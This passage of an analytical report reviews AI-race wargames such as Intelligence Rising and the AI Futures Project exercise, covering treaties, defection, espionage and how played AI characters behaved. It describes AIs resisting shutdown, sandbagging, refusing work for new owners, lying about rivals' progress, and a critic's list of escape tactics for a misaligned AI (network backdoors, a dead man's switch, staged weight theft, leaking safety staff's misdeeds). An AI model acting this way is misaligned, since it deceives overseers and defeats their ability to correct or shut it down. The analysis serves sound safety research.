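Teams in only a few of the 43 games agreed to slow RTAI down or develop it jointly, and somebody usually cheated. In the typical treaty that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, the US and China lead with support from the companies.

### The defection check

Facilitators can test an agreement with an optional rule called the defection check. Once the parties have signed, the facilitator secretly asks each of them whether it will comply or try to defect, which means breaking the agreement while others keep it. The facilitator also indicates how easy cheating would be, which depends on how much effort the parties put into verification. For example, cheating is hard if the US and China have spent several actions setting up inspections of data centres, but easy if they only signed a list of promises ten minutes before the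 end of the game.

Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity defects. Such a team has the most to gain from defecting, because a secret project with many dice is much more likely to succeed. Verification that deters a small team may therefore not deter a large one.

However, a defection can be likely even when each party will probably comply. If each of four parties independently has a 30% chance of defecting, there is a 76% chance that at least one will. The risk grows with each turn the treaty has to last. If the facilitator repeated the check every turn and each party complied 90% of the time, a treaty between four parties would have only a 28% chance of getting through three turns without a defection. A treaty between two parties would have a 53% chance, but the two governments can't simply leave the companies out, because the companies do most of the research.

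The check might also encourage cheating by inviting players to break a promise they might otherwise have kept without thinking. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report how many games used it, or whether agreements lasted longer without it. Still, players didn't take every option facilitators offered, as their refusals to delay deployment show.

### Last-minute deals

When players portray national leaders more realistically, the race often leads to negotiations just before the end. The players have only part of a half-hour turn to settle who may build RTAI, who may inspect the work and what the losing side gets. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that these talks usually fail. When players do reach a hasty agreement, somebody often defects, and the game can end in cyber or military conflict. Players may also care less about keeping their word when they know the game is nearly over.

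A shared danger can bring rivals together. Avin and colleagues give the examples of an unsafe technology nearing completion and the aftermath of a major accident. They found that players sometimes even excused earlier espionage, sabotage and poaching once they saw they needed each other. But a nearly finished RTAI system appears only in the last turn or two, so the motive to cooperate is strongest when players have the least time to set up verification.

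The facilitators think games end best when players recognise the problem early, build trust over years and eventually sign treaties with rigorous verification. In a five-turn game, players would have to begin by about the second turn, when many are still talking about privacy and disinformation.

### Secret research and stolen models

In most games, teams used their secret actions for underhand tactics that they condemned in public. The parties to a treaty therefore can't learn much about who is complying from each other's announcements.

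Spying partly fills this gap. Governments spy more than companies do, and not always by hacking. In one of the facilitators' examples, the Chinese government bribes Chinese nationals who work at Western AI companies to pass on research secrets. In another, Tencent is secretly trying to build RTAI, and the US government attacks the project with Microsoft's help.

Espionage is a poor substitute for inspection, though. Unlike an inspector, a spy who finds a secret project can steal or sabotage it as well as report it. A team that catches a rival breaking the treaty may have to admit to hacking before it can complain, and what it learns may tempt it to attack instead of renegotiating.

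Theft can also undermine a pause that everyone appears to be keeping. The treaty slows the parties' own research, but a team can skip that research by stealing a rival's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that victims were frequently "blindsided" late in the game, when they found that a rival might have made all their earlier successes worthless.

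A theft on the final turn can immediately change the race. The victim's side sometimes responded with cyberattacks or military force. In other games the blocs started negotiating, or nobody responded and both blocs rolled for the safety of their own RTAI.

The facilitators found that a build-up of cyber power could be more destabilising than a military build-up. They suggest this is because a team can build cyber power in secret, whereas everyone sees an army grow. Many players also seemed to feel that hacking broke fewer norms than using force. The rules contribute to this, since they give every team a hidden action each turn, and the facilitators expected deception in an implicitly zero-sum game. They also consider poor security at AI labs one of the most likely triggers of a conventional or nuclear war late in a real race, unless countries build RTAI together in a project like the International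 Space Station.

### A new president

The US team rolls for an election every two turns, and the result can bring in a president who doesn't want the treaty. When a Republican replaced a Democrat, the players often broke with the previous strategy on the next turn, and other states could no longer rely on American promises. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, these changes usually disrupted agreements and tended to end badly for the world. The disruption could be worse late in the game if AI had become a major political issue.

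A treaty that lasts four turns has to survive two elections. If each election has an even chance of changing the party in power, there is only a one-in-four chance that the same party stays in office throughout. China's players know when the next election is, so they have reason to be wary of making concessions in return for a promise the next president may not keep.

A change of party doesn't have to end a treaty. Players choose what the new president does after a dice roll settles the election, and they portrayed Republican presidents in very different ways. Players who had spent an hour negotiating as a Democrat may have assumed that a convincing Republican would cancel the agreement. The facilitators don't report what happened when a Democrat replaced a Republican, so it is hard to separate the effect of a party's policies from the effect of any change of government.

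### What the side that is behind does

In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from achieving RTAI. The attacker was usually a bloc, which could use public research or spying to learn how close the leader was. Some attacks were military, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues call these players "bad losers", but they also offer a more sympathetic explanation. RTAI could give the state that has it a decisive advantage over all others. Without a treaty that protects its independence, a state outside the winner's alliance may see deployment as a threat to its existence and feel justified in striking first.

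Attacks of this kind frequently ruined games in which teams had made strong efforts on safety. War reduces the number of data centres and researchers, destroys safety research and gives the survivors a reason to deploy in a hurry. Better safety research doesn't remove the motive for an attack. China's players might be alarmed precisely because they are convinced that Alphabet's system will do exactly what Alphabet wants. The facilitators say running the games has made them much more worried about a race leading to war.

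Game theory suggests that self-interest can lead a side to sabotage its rival, even if it doesn't resent losing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the US and China, starting with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. In Root's model, cooperation brings the most economic growth, yet both sides end up sabotaging each other. The possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. When Root adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or misaligned AI, cooperation can become worthwhile. These results depend on the model's payoffs, much as players' choices in Intelligence Rising depend partly on the victory conditions.

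Players also favoured sabotage in an exercise where they advised a president instead of trying to win a race. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six RAND sessions from 2025 in which the players, as senior US security officials, learned that a Chinese AI system was rapidly closing the security holes that gave American spies access to Chinese networks. Many wanted to sabotage the system or use the remaining access before it disappeared. They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power, even though they had little reliable intelligence about what the system could do. This makes it less likely that the attacks in Intelligence Rising come only from its victory conditions, though arguing for an attack in a meeting is easier than ordering one against a rival team that can retaliate. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game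 for studying when competitors resort to such attacks and how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the decision.

Before the endgame, military force mostly comes up around Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips that the teams depend on. When China seized the island's chip factories, US companies had to rely on the few factories elsewhere, while China sometimes gained compute if it could restart production. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, disruptions to the chip supply tended to slow AI progress but not stop it, and Taiwan, though important, didn't usually decide the game. For a treaty, the damage to trust may matter more than the lost chip supply. In one example, China blockades Taiwan's chip exports and the US response lowers global stability, even though the two sides avoid a wider war.

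### A session in Paris

A game can go wrong even when the teams have no treaty to break, as in the Paris session that TIME reported in August 2025. The US team banned chip exports to China in the simulated year 2026. The teams distrusted each other's intentions and kept putting their resources into more capable AI. After a turn in which no team invested in safety research, Gruetzemacher told the players that a catastrophe was now a matter of when. He also suggested that the world might stand a chance if they worked together.

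The teams kept racing, and in 2027 one deployed a powerful system without being sure it was safe. The system improved itself, found security flaws that let it escape human control, and wiped out humanity using new nanotechnology.

The players had little simulated time to build trust. They went from the chip ban to extinction by the following year, whereas games in the earlier review often covered more than a decade. The chip ban also gave China's players an early reason to doubt any American offer. The facilitator had told the players about the danger and recommended cooperation, but this didn't prevent extinction.

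One session can't show how often this happens, and the ending depended heavily on the designers' assumptions. As TIME points out, the rules reflect their view that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and is highly likely to be dangerous. Gruetzemacher said he wanted players to leave with a "more visceral sense" of how fast things could go wrong. The nanotechnology came from the rules and the facilitator's judgement, so the players' own decision to deploy an uncertain system is better evidence of how they behave.

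### Promising to leave the loser alone

If the trailing side attacks because it expects to lose its independence, the leading side could promise to respect that independence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that agreements protecting the autonomy and values of rival states are often necessary for the best outcomes, and critical when a single RTAI system is likely to dominate. Democratic and authoritarian leaders would each have to accept that the other form of government might last indefinitely, which players often found difficult.

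A promise of autonomy might keep a trailing state from attacking the leader. Suppose the state values stopping the leader and carrying on as equals at 100, losing the race but staying independent at 60, and either a catastrophe or the loss of its independence at 0. Suppose also that an attack has a 30% chance of stopping the leader and otherwise ends in catastrophe, so it is worth 30 on average. If the state expects to lose its independence by waiting, then waiting is worth 0 and it attacks, but if it fully trusts the promise, waiting is worth 60 and it holds back.

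Real trust would be somewhere in between. With these scores, the state should wait only if it thinks the winner is at least 50% likely to keep the promise. If a lead in cyber power raises the attack's chance of success to 50%, that threshold rises to about 83%. The same promise could therefore keep the peace between evenly matched sides and fail when the trailing side has a strong cyber force.

Suppose China promises that if it develops RTAI first, it will still let Western states develop their own, perhaps with some restrictions. Gruetzemacher and the other facilitators point out that China could break this promise once it has RTAI. They think the promise would need technical safeguards inside the AI system and strong institutions to back it up. Other states would have to help develop those safeguards and check that China had installed them, which would require unprecedented cooperation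 on some of the most sensitive technology a state has.

Ensuring that a winner keeps a promise of autonomy is harder than verifying a pause. Inspectors can look for forbidden research while the pause is in effect, and the other parties can respond if inspectors find any. A promise of autonomy matters most after one side has won, when the others may no longer be able to respond. Intelligence Rising provides little evidence about whether winners would keep such promises, because play usually ends soon after the safety check.

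The parties would also have to agree on what autonomy means. If China won and Western states had to use its system, that system might follow the Chinese government's principles on censorship and the monitoring of citizens. If they could build their own, China might decide that it was giving up too much. The same problem would arise in reverse if the US won. Some governments also have aims that a promise of mutual autonomy would rule out. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention Russia's attempts to annex territory, China's position on Taiwan and the conflict between the two Koreas. They don't know whether the dangers of AI would make governments more willing to settle these disputes.

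### What the successful games had in common

The games that went well almost always involved coordination between actors with strong reasons to compete, especially between states. Some players shared research findings or coordinated their safety work, while others created regulation that applied to everyone. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that early pauses and safety champions also helped, but that neither guaranteed a good ending.

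The facilitators don't report how many games went well, but they say their optimism is based on "a handful". They consider nationalised companies combined with international agreements the most promising arrangement. Only a small number of games had both, and even in those, deception could make the agreement collapse and lead to conflict.

The facilitators came to believe that an agreement on safety research can be worth having even if some parties contribute very little. Suppose again that one team's system has a 95% chance of being safe and two rivals' systems have an 80% chance each, so the chance that all three are safe is 61%. If the first team shares its safety research and this raises each rival's chance to 90%, the combined chance rises to 77%. The rivals benefit while contributing little, but the first team is also much less likely to suffer from their mistakes.

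## The AI Futures Project exercise and what its players did

In the AI Futures exercise, the AI is a character from the first turn. One person at the table knows its goals, and the others may have to guess them from what it says and does. In Intelligence Rising, nobody plays the AI, and players roll dice when they deploy an advanced system to find out whether it is safe.

The exercise also covers much less time than Intelligence Rising, in which a single turn covers two years. A four-hour session has room for at most eight turns, which together would cover no more than two years.

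### Where play begins and who takes part

The original version begins in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, just as AI is starting to speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project chose this date because it considers April 2027 the last point in the scenario that comes close to a robust prediction. It thinks governments are unlikely to intervene heavily before a company has automated the work of a research engineer, and it doubts that any AI company will soon have security good enough to keep China out. After that point, it expects major governments to consider extreme moves. Players therefore begin in a close race that they didn't choose to start.

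The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance set its 2026 session in January 2028 instead. The AI at the start of the game works like a remote employee, codes as well as the company's best engineers, and matches human experts in a growing range of other tasks.

The cast varies between sessions. Some, unlike the one in Montréal, have included Europe and more than one AI company. In the session that Adler describes, one person played the US President, another played the Chief of Staff, and one man played the whole AI safety ecosystem. Casting affects which disagreements can come up. The President and the Chief of Staff can argue with each other, but one man is unlikely to act out a split between safety researchers who want to work inside the company and those who want to protest outside it.

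The Montréal organisers asked players to act as their character realistically would, given what that character knows and what incentives it has. Intelligence Rising has victory conditions, so players may race there simply to win. Racing in an AI Futures game is more likely to reflect what a player believes a real president or chief executive would do. This belief may be well informed, since past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as congressional staffers and journalists. But Adler writes that his group hoped to steer the simulation to a peaceful ending, and a player with that hope might make a president more cooperative than they expect a real one to be.

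The facilitator has to make rulings quickly. One player wished the simulated world would respond accurately to players' creative strategies, but felt this was limited by how much time the facilitator had to improvise rulings.

### How the AI gets its goals

The AI's player draws the AI's goals at random, and they can be aligned, misaligned or a mixture. A participant described one mixture in which the AI shared the values its developers had written down for it but also had a short-sighted habit of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how its work is scored.

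A session can have more than one AI character, for example an American one and a Chinese one. In at least one session, the AI's player kept the result of the draw secret until the game ended.

The organisers decide which goals the AI can have and how likely each one is, so the share of games with a misaligned AI mostly reflects their judgement. According to Adler, the team shares his view that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave the way people want. A designer who was more optimistic about alignment could make a misaligned AI less likely without changing any other rule.

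### What the organisers have published

The AI Futures Project describes the results of its more than 30 sessions only in general terms. Most end with the development of superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Cyberattacks always occur, and Taiwan "sometimes" gets invaded. The organisation does not say how many groups raced to the end, how many agreed to a pause, how many pauses held, or how many games ended well.

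The remark about superintelligence comes closest to being evidence about slowing down, but it fits very different games. One group might pause for three months to do safety research and then build superintelligence carefully, while another might build it without ever discussing a pause. Both would count among the "most". A group that was still racing as hard as it could when the four hours ran out would count as a session without superintelligence. "Most" of 30 could also mean anything from 16 to 29.

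The organisation also reports that the AI sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes doesn't. Since the AI's starting goals are random, this result is partly due to chance. It would be more useful to know how often players with a misaligned AI noticed in time, and what they did about it.

The cyberattacks are better evidence of what players choose, because they happened in every session, with many different groups. Players also frequently stole research and AI models in Intelligence Rising. But the AI Futures exercise starts just after China has stolen the American company's AI, so players on both sides know from the briefing that hacking works.

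*AI 2027* drew on more than a dozen early sessions of the exercise, and the Montréal organisers then recommended the scenario to players as background reading. Players who have just read a detailed story about a race between the US and China may well act out something similar, so a session that ends like *AI 2027* only weakly supports the forecast.

The team has looked for a developer to build an online version in which language models could play the other characters. It hopes that millions of people will eventually play it. The software could log every decision, making pauses and defections easy to count. But if a language model played China, the counts would partly measure that model's predictions of how China would behave.

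### A version for animal advocates

Other groups have adapted the exercise, and one of them, Sentient Futures, has published more about how its games ended. Sentient Futures, which is concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, first ran the AI Futures exercise unchanged to learn how it worked. It then wrote a scenario about farming and animal welfare, ran that at a conference, and revised it for a session in Warsaw in September 2025 with 19 leaders of the animal movement. *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes the Warsaw session, in which pairs of players took roles such as governments, AI companies, meat producers, advocates and funders, and played four rounds in three hours.

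The game began in January 2029, and after the second round the facilitators announced that American companies had developed AGI. The US tightened its controls on chip exports. China sped up its own production and made a deal with the EU for chip components. At some point the players agreed to pause AI development, but the agreement soon collapsed. China then stockpiled food in preparation for war, and by the last turn the blocs seemed to be heading for a world war.

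According to Sentient Futures, all its runs moved towards conflict between the US and China in their final turns, though there were only two or three runs. The players were animal advocates who had come to test strategies for helping animals, but they spent so much of the game on the AI race that the organisers would consider requiring more actions to be about animals next time. So the racing in these games probably doesn't come only from players who work on AI and expect a race. The format may have encouraged it, because the scenario had US and Chinese governments with competing interests, and players who represent great powers tend to find great-power politics absorbing.

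Sentient Futures doesn't explain why the pause failed. Its list of roles doesn't include an AI, so apparently no player tried to undermine the agreement on an AI's behalf.

The Warsaw game also included a strike by vegan employees at a major AI company over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike succeeded briefly, but once the company had AGI, it no longer needed these employees, and the US government ordered that they be fired. If this is realistic, employees who want to slow their company down have to act before AI can do their jobs.

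### Adler's session as the AI

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, published his account in June 2025. He was familiar with the ideas behind the exercise, since the AI Futures Project lists him among the people who reviewed drafts of *AI 2027*. Less than two weeks before publishing the account, he had warned in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, that an AI with a survival instinct would be dangerous.

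The dice gave him a character with that problem, since it would put its own survival first. Such an AI might have no reason to harm anyone while its existence is safe. It could do excellent research and give honest advice for several turns, and the human players could reasonably conclude that it was aligned. The conflict would appear when they considered shutting it down, retraining it or replacing it with a newer model, and by then they might depend on it for most of their research.

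This makes slowing down harder than it is in Intelligence Rising. There, a team that delays deployment risks losing the race, but no one plays the finished system, so it can't object. In Adler's session, his character, the AI, would have had a reason to resist being switched off, but might not have had one to resist a decision to leave it running and stop building successors. That decision could even have suited an AI that didn't want to be replaced.

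Adler's character grew more capable each round, including at training even more powerful AI systems, but he points out that his own plans were probably all worse than what a real superintelligence could think of. A facilitator can partly compensate by letting more of the AI's actions succeed, but can't easily give the AI a strategy that nobody in the room has thought of.

### AIs that refused to build their successors

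In one session, all the AIs were misaligned, but their players chose not to have them improve themselves rapidly into superintelligences because they reasoned that the AIs wouldn't be able to control what they built. Someone who was apparently one of the organisers described the session in an online discussion.

Human companies face the same problem when they build an AI they may not be able to control, yet no team in Intelligence Rising delayed deployment for safety reasons. The AIs may have had an advantage because they had less doubt about the danger. A misaligned AI has direct evidence that the methods for giving an AI certain goals are unreliable, because its own developers tried and failed, while a chief executive usually has only arguments and ambiguous test results.

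People in the same discussion disagreed about whether real AIs would hold back. One objected that misaligned AIs would be in a race too, since an AI that refused to build its successor might expect another company's AI to go ahead anyway. Training may also favour AIs that believe whatever makes them productive researchers, for example that their current alignment methods will probably work on the next model.

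Someone else replied that humans race largely because they are unsure whether the danger is real or how great it is. As AIs became more capable, they would get better at answering that question, and perhaps at coordinating, while humans' abilities would stay the same.

Another objection was that the AIs' refusal makes sense only if alignment is close to impossible. If the problem is only slightly too hard for humans, a slightly smarter AI might solve it and then build a successor that shares its goals. This wouldn't necessarily help the humans, because a misaligned AI could make its successor loyal to itself.

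One session is not conclusive, but it suggests that humans may not be the ones who cause a slowdown in these games. If the organisers published a count of pauses, it would be more useful if it also recorded who stopped the work and why.

### An aligned AI that looked like a threat

The AI's behaviour can also mislead players when its goals are good. In another story from the discussion, which the teller had heard second-hand, the Western AI was aligned but the other players didn't know this. Whenever the Western governments tried to find out what it could do, it announced that it was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. The other Western players were horrified and thought it was misaligned. After the game, the AI's player said they had wanted to ensure a smooth transition to a world with AGI.

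The other players' reaction was reasonable. AI safety researchers commonly treat hiding abilities as a warning sign, because a misaligned AI could do it to avoid being restricted. An AI that admits to hiding its abilities is less deceptive than one that pretends to be weak, but its developers still can't measure what it can do.

The more often an aligned AI would also refuse to work, the less a refusal should worry players. If half of all AIs in the game are misaligned, and misaligned AIs refuse 40% of the time and aligned ones 20%, then a refusal raises the chance that the AI is misaligned from 50% to about 67%. If both kinds refuse equally often, the chance stays at 50%.

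One participant recalled a third AI that went further. After the Trump administration took over the American AI company, the AI refused to do any more work on improving AI until people it trusted were in charge. The US was still racing with China, and the AI was willing to sabotage China's progress in the meantime. Another participant described a similar game, in which the AI had the values its developers intended but didn't trust the company's leadership, by then Trump, to share them. This participant thought the game was unrealistic because the group had started with an optimistic mix of AI values.

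These AIs were effectively on strike, and they had much more bargaining power than the employees in Warsaw, who lost their influence when AI could replace them. A government racing China can't easily replace its best AI.

The strikes also complicate the case for nationalising AI companies. A government can reassign a company's human researchers to safety work, but in an AI Futures game the most important researcher may be the AI, and it may refuse to work for the new owner. That refusal could be good or bad, depending on who has taken over and on the AI's goals. The players would have to judge both during a race, and a misaligned AI could give the same reasons for refusing as an aligned one.

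### Moves against a slowdown that nobody tried

Players of misaligned AIs may also have been less dangerous than they could have been. In the more hopeful of *AI 2027*'s two endings, the leading company slows down after becoming suspicious of Agent-4, its misaligned AI. A committee has the shared memory bank locked, which makes it harder for the copies of Agent-4 to coordinate. A critic of the scenario asked online why Agent-4 would have let this happen. If there was a serious chance of a slowdown, doing nothing was risky for Agent-4, and it seemed to have safer options.

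The critic suggested that Agent-4 could have hidden a backdoor in the company's network, or a dead man's switch to help it escape if the company shut it down or reduced its capacity. It could have let a competitor steal its weights and made the theft look like an ordinary security failure. It could also have interfered in company politics by leaking the misdeeds of employees and committee members who favoured safety, or by giving better advice to the people who wanted to go faster.

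One of the organisers replied that none of these strategies had come up in their games, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. The organiser found the strategies plausible but thought the backdoor and the staged theft were probably riskier for Agent-4 than the politics. The organiser took the politics mainly as a reason to consider the slowdown ending less likely, and called the objection the best the team had received.

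The discussion also covered whether humans could take Agent-4 by surprise. The committee might decide in private and act at once. But somebody would have to plan, write and test the lock beforehand, and Agent-4 was responsible for the company's cybersecurity. A similar problem already existed outside the game. In April 2025, Adler warned that AI companies were using their own models to secure the systems those models run on, and argued that they should monitor this work for signs of deception.

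If players never tried the AI's best moves against a slowdown, any pauses in these games were probably easier to achieve than they would be against a capable misaligned AI. But the games may also have made pauses harder than they would be in reality, because a player who is told at the start that their character is misaligned may plot more deliberately than a real AI with confused or inconsistent goals would.

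### Disagreements the AI can use

An AI that wants to avoid a shutdown can benefit from disagreements the human players already have, so it may not need to escape or attack anyone. In an invented example, the company's safety team reports on the third turn that the AI may have lied about a test. The President wants to pause for a turn, but the company's leaders fear that China will overtake them, so both ask the AI how far behind China is. If the AI's character wants to keep running, its player can answer "two months" whether or not that is true.

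The President could check with the intelligence agencies, but they may be using the same AI to analyse what they collect. The safety team could run more tests, but this takes time, and each turn covers one to three months, during which China may be catching up. Meanwhile, the AI's player can tell the company's leadership that the safety team misread the result, and offer the President a new cyberweapon. If the humans are still arguing when the half-hour ends, the work continues.

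In the early version of Intelligence Rising, a shared danger sometimes led rivals to cooperate, but when someone plays the AI, rivals can disagree about whether the danger is real. The US and China might stop together if both were sure that their AIs were misaligned. But if the American players have seen only one suspicious test, China's players may suspect that the Americans' warning is a trick to slow them down. China's players may also be taking advice from their own AI, whose player has separate secret goals.

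## Two AI Futures sessions in which one government wanted a pause

A government that takes the danger of AI seriously still has to get its rival to pause. In one AI Futures session, the organisers gave the US a capable president who feared an AI takeover. The president led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In another session, China was cautious and competent but couldn't get a pause, and the AIs won easily.

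A player in both sessions published an account of them, mostly about the one in which China was cautious. The sessions followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what happened at a meeting but not who took part, so the player didn't reveal their own role.

### The two set-ups

The game with the worried president resembled "Plan A", the AI Futures Project's name for an agreement between the US and China to slow AI down and check that neither is cheating. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Nick Marsh describes three worse plans the group also considers. In Plan B, the US government builds a lead of at least a year without a strong agreement and uses it for alignment research. In Plan C, a somewhat worried company tries to do the same with little government involvement, and in Plan D the companies simply race. Marsh thought C or D was the most likely and A the least likely.

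AI Futures Project later published its own Plan A scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast, and the group puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries have to behave believably, which includes thwarting America when it suits them. The game made much the same assumption, with a president who was far more worried and more competent than the player expects a real one to be.

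In the other game, "Optimal China", the Chinese government considered both an AI catastrophe and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The players representing the AI companies, the safety community and Europe acted as they expected their real counterparts to act, and the AI's player drew the AI's goals at random, as usual.

### Why China accepts almost any offer

What a side will accept in a negotiation depends on what it gets if the talks fail, known as its best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA). If talks failed in the Plan A game, the US could win the race and accept some risk of an AI takeover. China would lose the race and still face the takeover risk, since an American AI that escaped human control would threaten everyone.

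A made-up example shows how much room this leaves for a deal. Suppose that if nobody pauses and humans stay in control, the US gets 90% of the wealth and power that AI creates and China gets 10%. Suppose also that both governments believe racing has a 50% chance of ending in an AI takeover, which would leave them with nothing, and that a pause would cut the risk to 10%. Racing then gives the US 45% of the total on average and China 5%. With a pause, the US breaks even if it gets half of the total, because a 90% chance of 50% also averages 45%. China breaks even with just under 6%. Any deal that gives China between 6% and 50% is better for both than racing.

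China would prefer to be near the top of that range, but it has no good way to insist. The player found that China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. When China made a counterproposal, even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the US.

The published scenario uses similar reasoning. According to Astral Codex Ten, China agrees partly because it shares America's worries about the speed of AI progress, and partly because it is losing, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

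Real Chinese leaders may be harder to satisfy than the people who play them. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China is driven by more than a fear of being overtaken, because the Communist Party sees technological self-reliance as essential to the security of its rule. A government that thinks this way might turn down a 6% share, or even 30%, if the deal left it dependent on American technology. In a four-hour game, the person playing China can accept a small share without having to defend it to the rest of the Party.

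### Why a worried China had so little to offer

In the Optimal China game, the government that wanted the pause was also losing. The same numbers can model this if we replace the worried president with one who puts the takeover risk at 10% whether or not anyone pauses. Racing is then worth 81 points to the US, which would have to keep 90% of the total under a deal to break even. That leaves at most 10% for China, which is what it would get by losing the race.

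China might still gain from such a deal, because it believes that racing is much more dangerous than pausing. But the deal would leave the US as dominant as if it had won the race, and the organisers had told China's players that this was unacceptable too, so no deal is acceptable to both sides. With these numbers, the largest share the US would give up equals the president's estimate of the risk from racing, so a president who put the risk at 30% would give up to 30%. China could therefore gain more by raising that estimate than by offering any concession.

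The player concluded that China could be ahead of the US on safety, put all its resources into closing the compute gap, and still be in a difficult position. A US president who isn't worried about a takeover has little reason to make concessions in exchange for China's safety research. Giving the research away could even backfire. Marsh points out that making a race less risky also makes racing more attractive, which can reduce the range of deals that both sides would accept.

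Compute was China's other weakness. One participant, apparently an organiser, recalled that the AIs running in OpenAI's data centres made up about 20% of all AIs at the start of the game and just over half at one point. The five largest groups of AIs controlled roughly 90% of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people.

The real gap is also large. Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. The American companies would spend an average of about $160 billion each, roughly nine times Alibaba's yearly average. Chan thought the US would have the decisive advantage if only compute and the race to AGI mattered.

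A bigger American lead can make a pause either more or less likely, depending on who wants it. Marsh discusses policies such as export controls on chips, which improve America's position if the talks fail and worsen China's. These could push China to negotiate if the US wants a deal and China is stalling, but if China is the one asking, as in the Optimal China game, a stronger US has even less reason to agree. Opinions within the AI Futures Project differ on whether export controls are a good idea.

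Signing an agreement wouldn't necessarily make up for a lack of power either. In the published scenario, governments can see how each other's companies train AI, and they ban practices that most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this makes the agreement only a way for countries to use force with better information. If China can't get Brazil to support a counterproposal, it might join such an agreement and still fail to get a dangerous practice banned.

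### The warning that never came

China's best hope in the Optimal China game may have been alarming evidence from an American lab. If safety tests had caught the AI trying to seize power, the US might have started to see danger in racing and some value in a pause.

The AI badly wanted power, but it had ethical limits on how it would pursue it. The American companies mainly tested for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway, so it could pass without hiding anything or pretending to be weak. An AI with no interest in power would have passed too, so the companies couldn't tell from the results whether this one wanted power.

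A better test would need to give the AI realistic chances to gain influence by legitimate means, such as becoming the adviser everyone relies on. The player didn't know of any really good tests for power-seeking or persuasion, and thought the hard part was building suitable test environments. It is also hard to define failure, because persuading a president to adopt a sensible policy is part of the AI's job, and a power-seeking AI might give the same advice for the first few months.

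The player came away thinking that an AI can effectively take over the world when it is very good at persuading people but not yet superhuman. Once AIs are capable enough, everyone with power needs AI advisers, and the AIs can exploit any conflict between the humans they advise. Even an AI that follows its developers' written rules and accepts correction can become dangerous if it persuades the people in charge to rewrite the rules to suit its own values.

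One of the AIs' goals in this game was to follow rules like those in OpenAI's published specification for its models, which the players used as a reference. The AIs put principles such as human rights first, followed by the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. When a power struggle broke out at an American lab, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write those instructions. AIs with different instructions also came into conflict. Someone looking for a single disloyal AI could easily have missed what was happening.

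The player wasn't sure that real AIs will be as persuasive as those in the games. Whoever plays the AI only has to convince a few people at a table, and the facilitator can rule that the rest of the world goes along. But even if real AIs aren't superhumanly persuasive, a company that tests only for sabotage and lying will miss an AI that seeks power without doing either.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, agreed that China was in a rough position but thought its players could have been bolder. He wanted to replay the scenario to see whether China could win by pushing harder for a deal early on.

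China had little time to do so. The game began about nine months, or three to nine turns, before superintelligence. An agreement also needs inspections, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that the equipment for monitoring data centres under the published plan would take one or two years to prepare. Even if the US had agreed on the first turn, the two countries would probably have had to use cruder methods, such as switching data centres off. Marsh expects AI companies to lobby hard against that, because they would lose most of their revenue.

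Marsh's advice to the US government suggests that China could start with a more modest proposal. He recommends that the two countries first agree to be open about their AI progress and let each other verify their large data centres. This wouldn't in itself limit the US strategically, so a president who isn't worried about a takeover would have less reason to refuse. It would also prepare the two countries for a stricter agreement if alarming evidence turned up. He wants planning to begin as soon as possible, since verification gets harder as China makes more of its own chips and the world's stock of compute grows.

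A riskier approach would be to make racing less attractive to the US. In the earlier example, racing was worth 81 points to the unworried president. If China could threaten an attack with a 40% chance of ruining everything the US hoped to gain, racing would be worth only about 49, and the US would do better under a pause that gave China as much as 46%. But the threat works only if the US believes it, and China may end up having to attack, as trailing sides did in quite a few games of Intelligence Rising.

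Force did change the balance of compute in the game the player described. Non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres containing much of the world's supply, which made Taiwan even more important. If, for example, the world's stock of chips equals 40 months of Taiwanese production, one more month adds 2.5%. After strikes that destroy three-quarters of the stock, a month's production adds 10%. A country that was far behind could then catch up much faster if it could get the new chips.

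### What the two games can show

The organisers of the Plan A game wrote the president as wanting a pause, so the game isn't evidence of how often players would choose one. The two games are better evidence of which government can get a pause once it wants one.

The two games suggest that humans are more likely to win when the US is the government that wants a pause, and the bargaining argument gives a reason to expect this. But in the Optimal China game, the random draw produced a power-hungry AI. With an aligned AI, the humans might have survived without any pause. The skill of the players also matters, as Kokotajlo's criticism of China's play implies. And even if humans won half of all games regardless of who wanted a pause, they would have a one-in-four chance of winning the first game and losing the second.

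The organisers could learn more by giving the AI the same goals in every game and changing only which governments are worried. Two worried governments might agree quickly, or they might spend the nine months arguing about inspections. A rerun of Optimal China in which China proposes a deal on the first turn would test Kokotajlo's suggestion. If China played boldly in several games and still failed in the same way, poor play would be a less convincing explanation.

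## Two contrasting formats: RAND's Day After exercises and The Endgame

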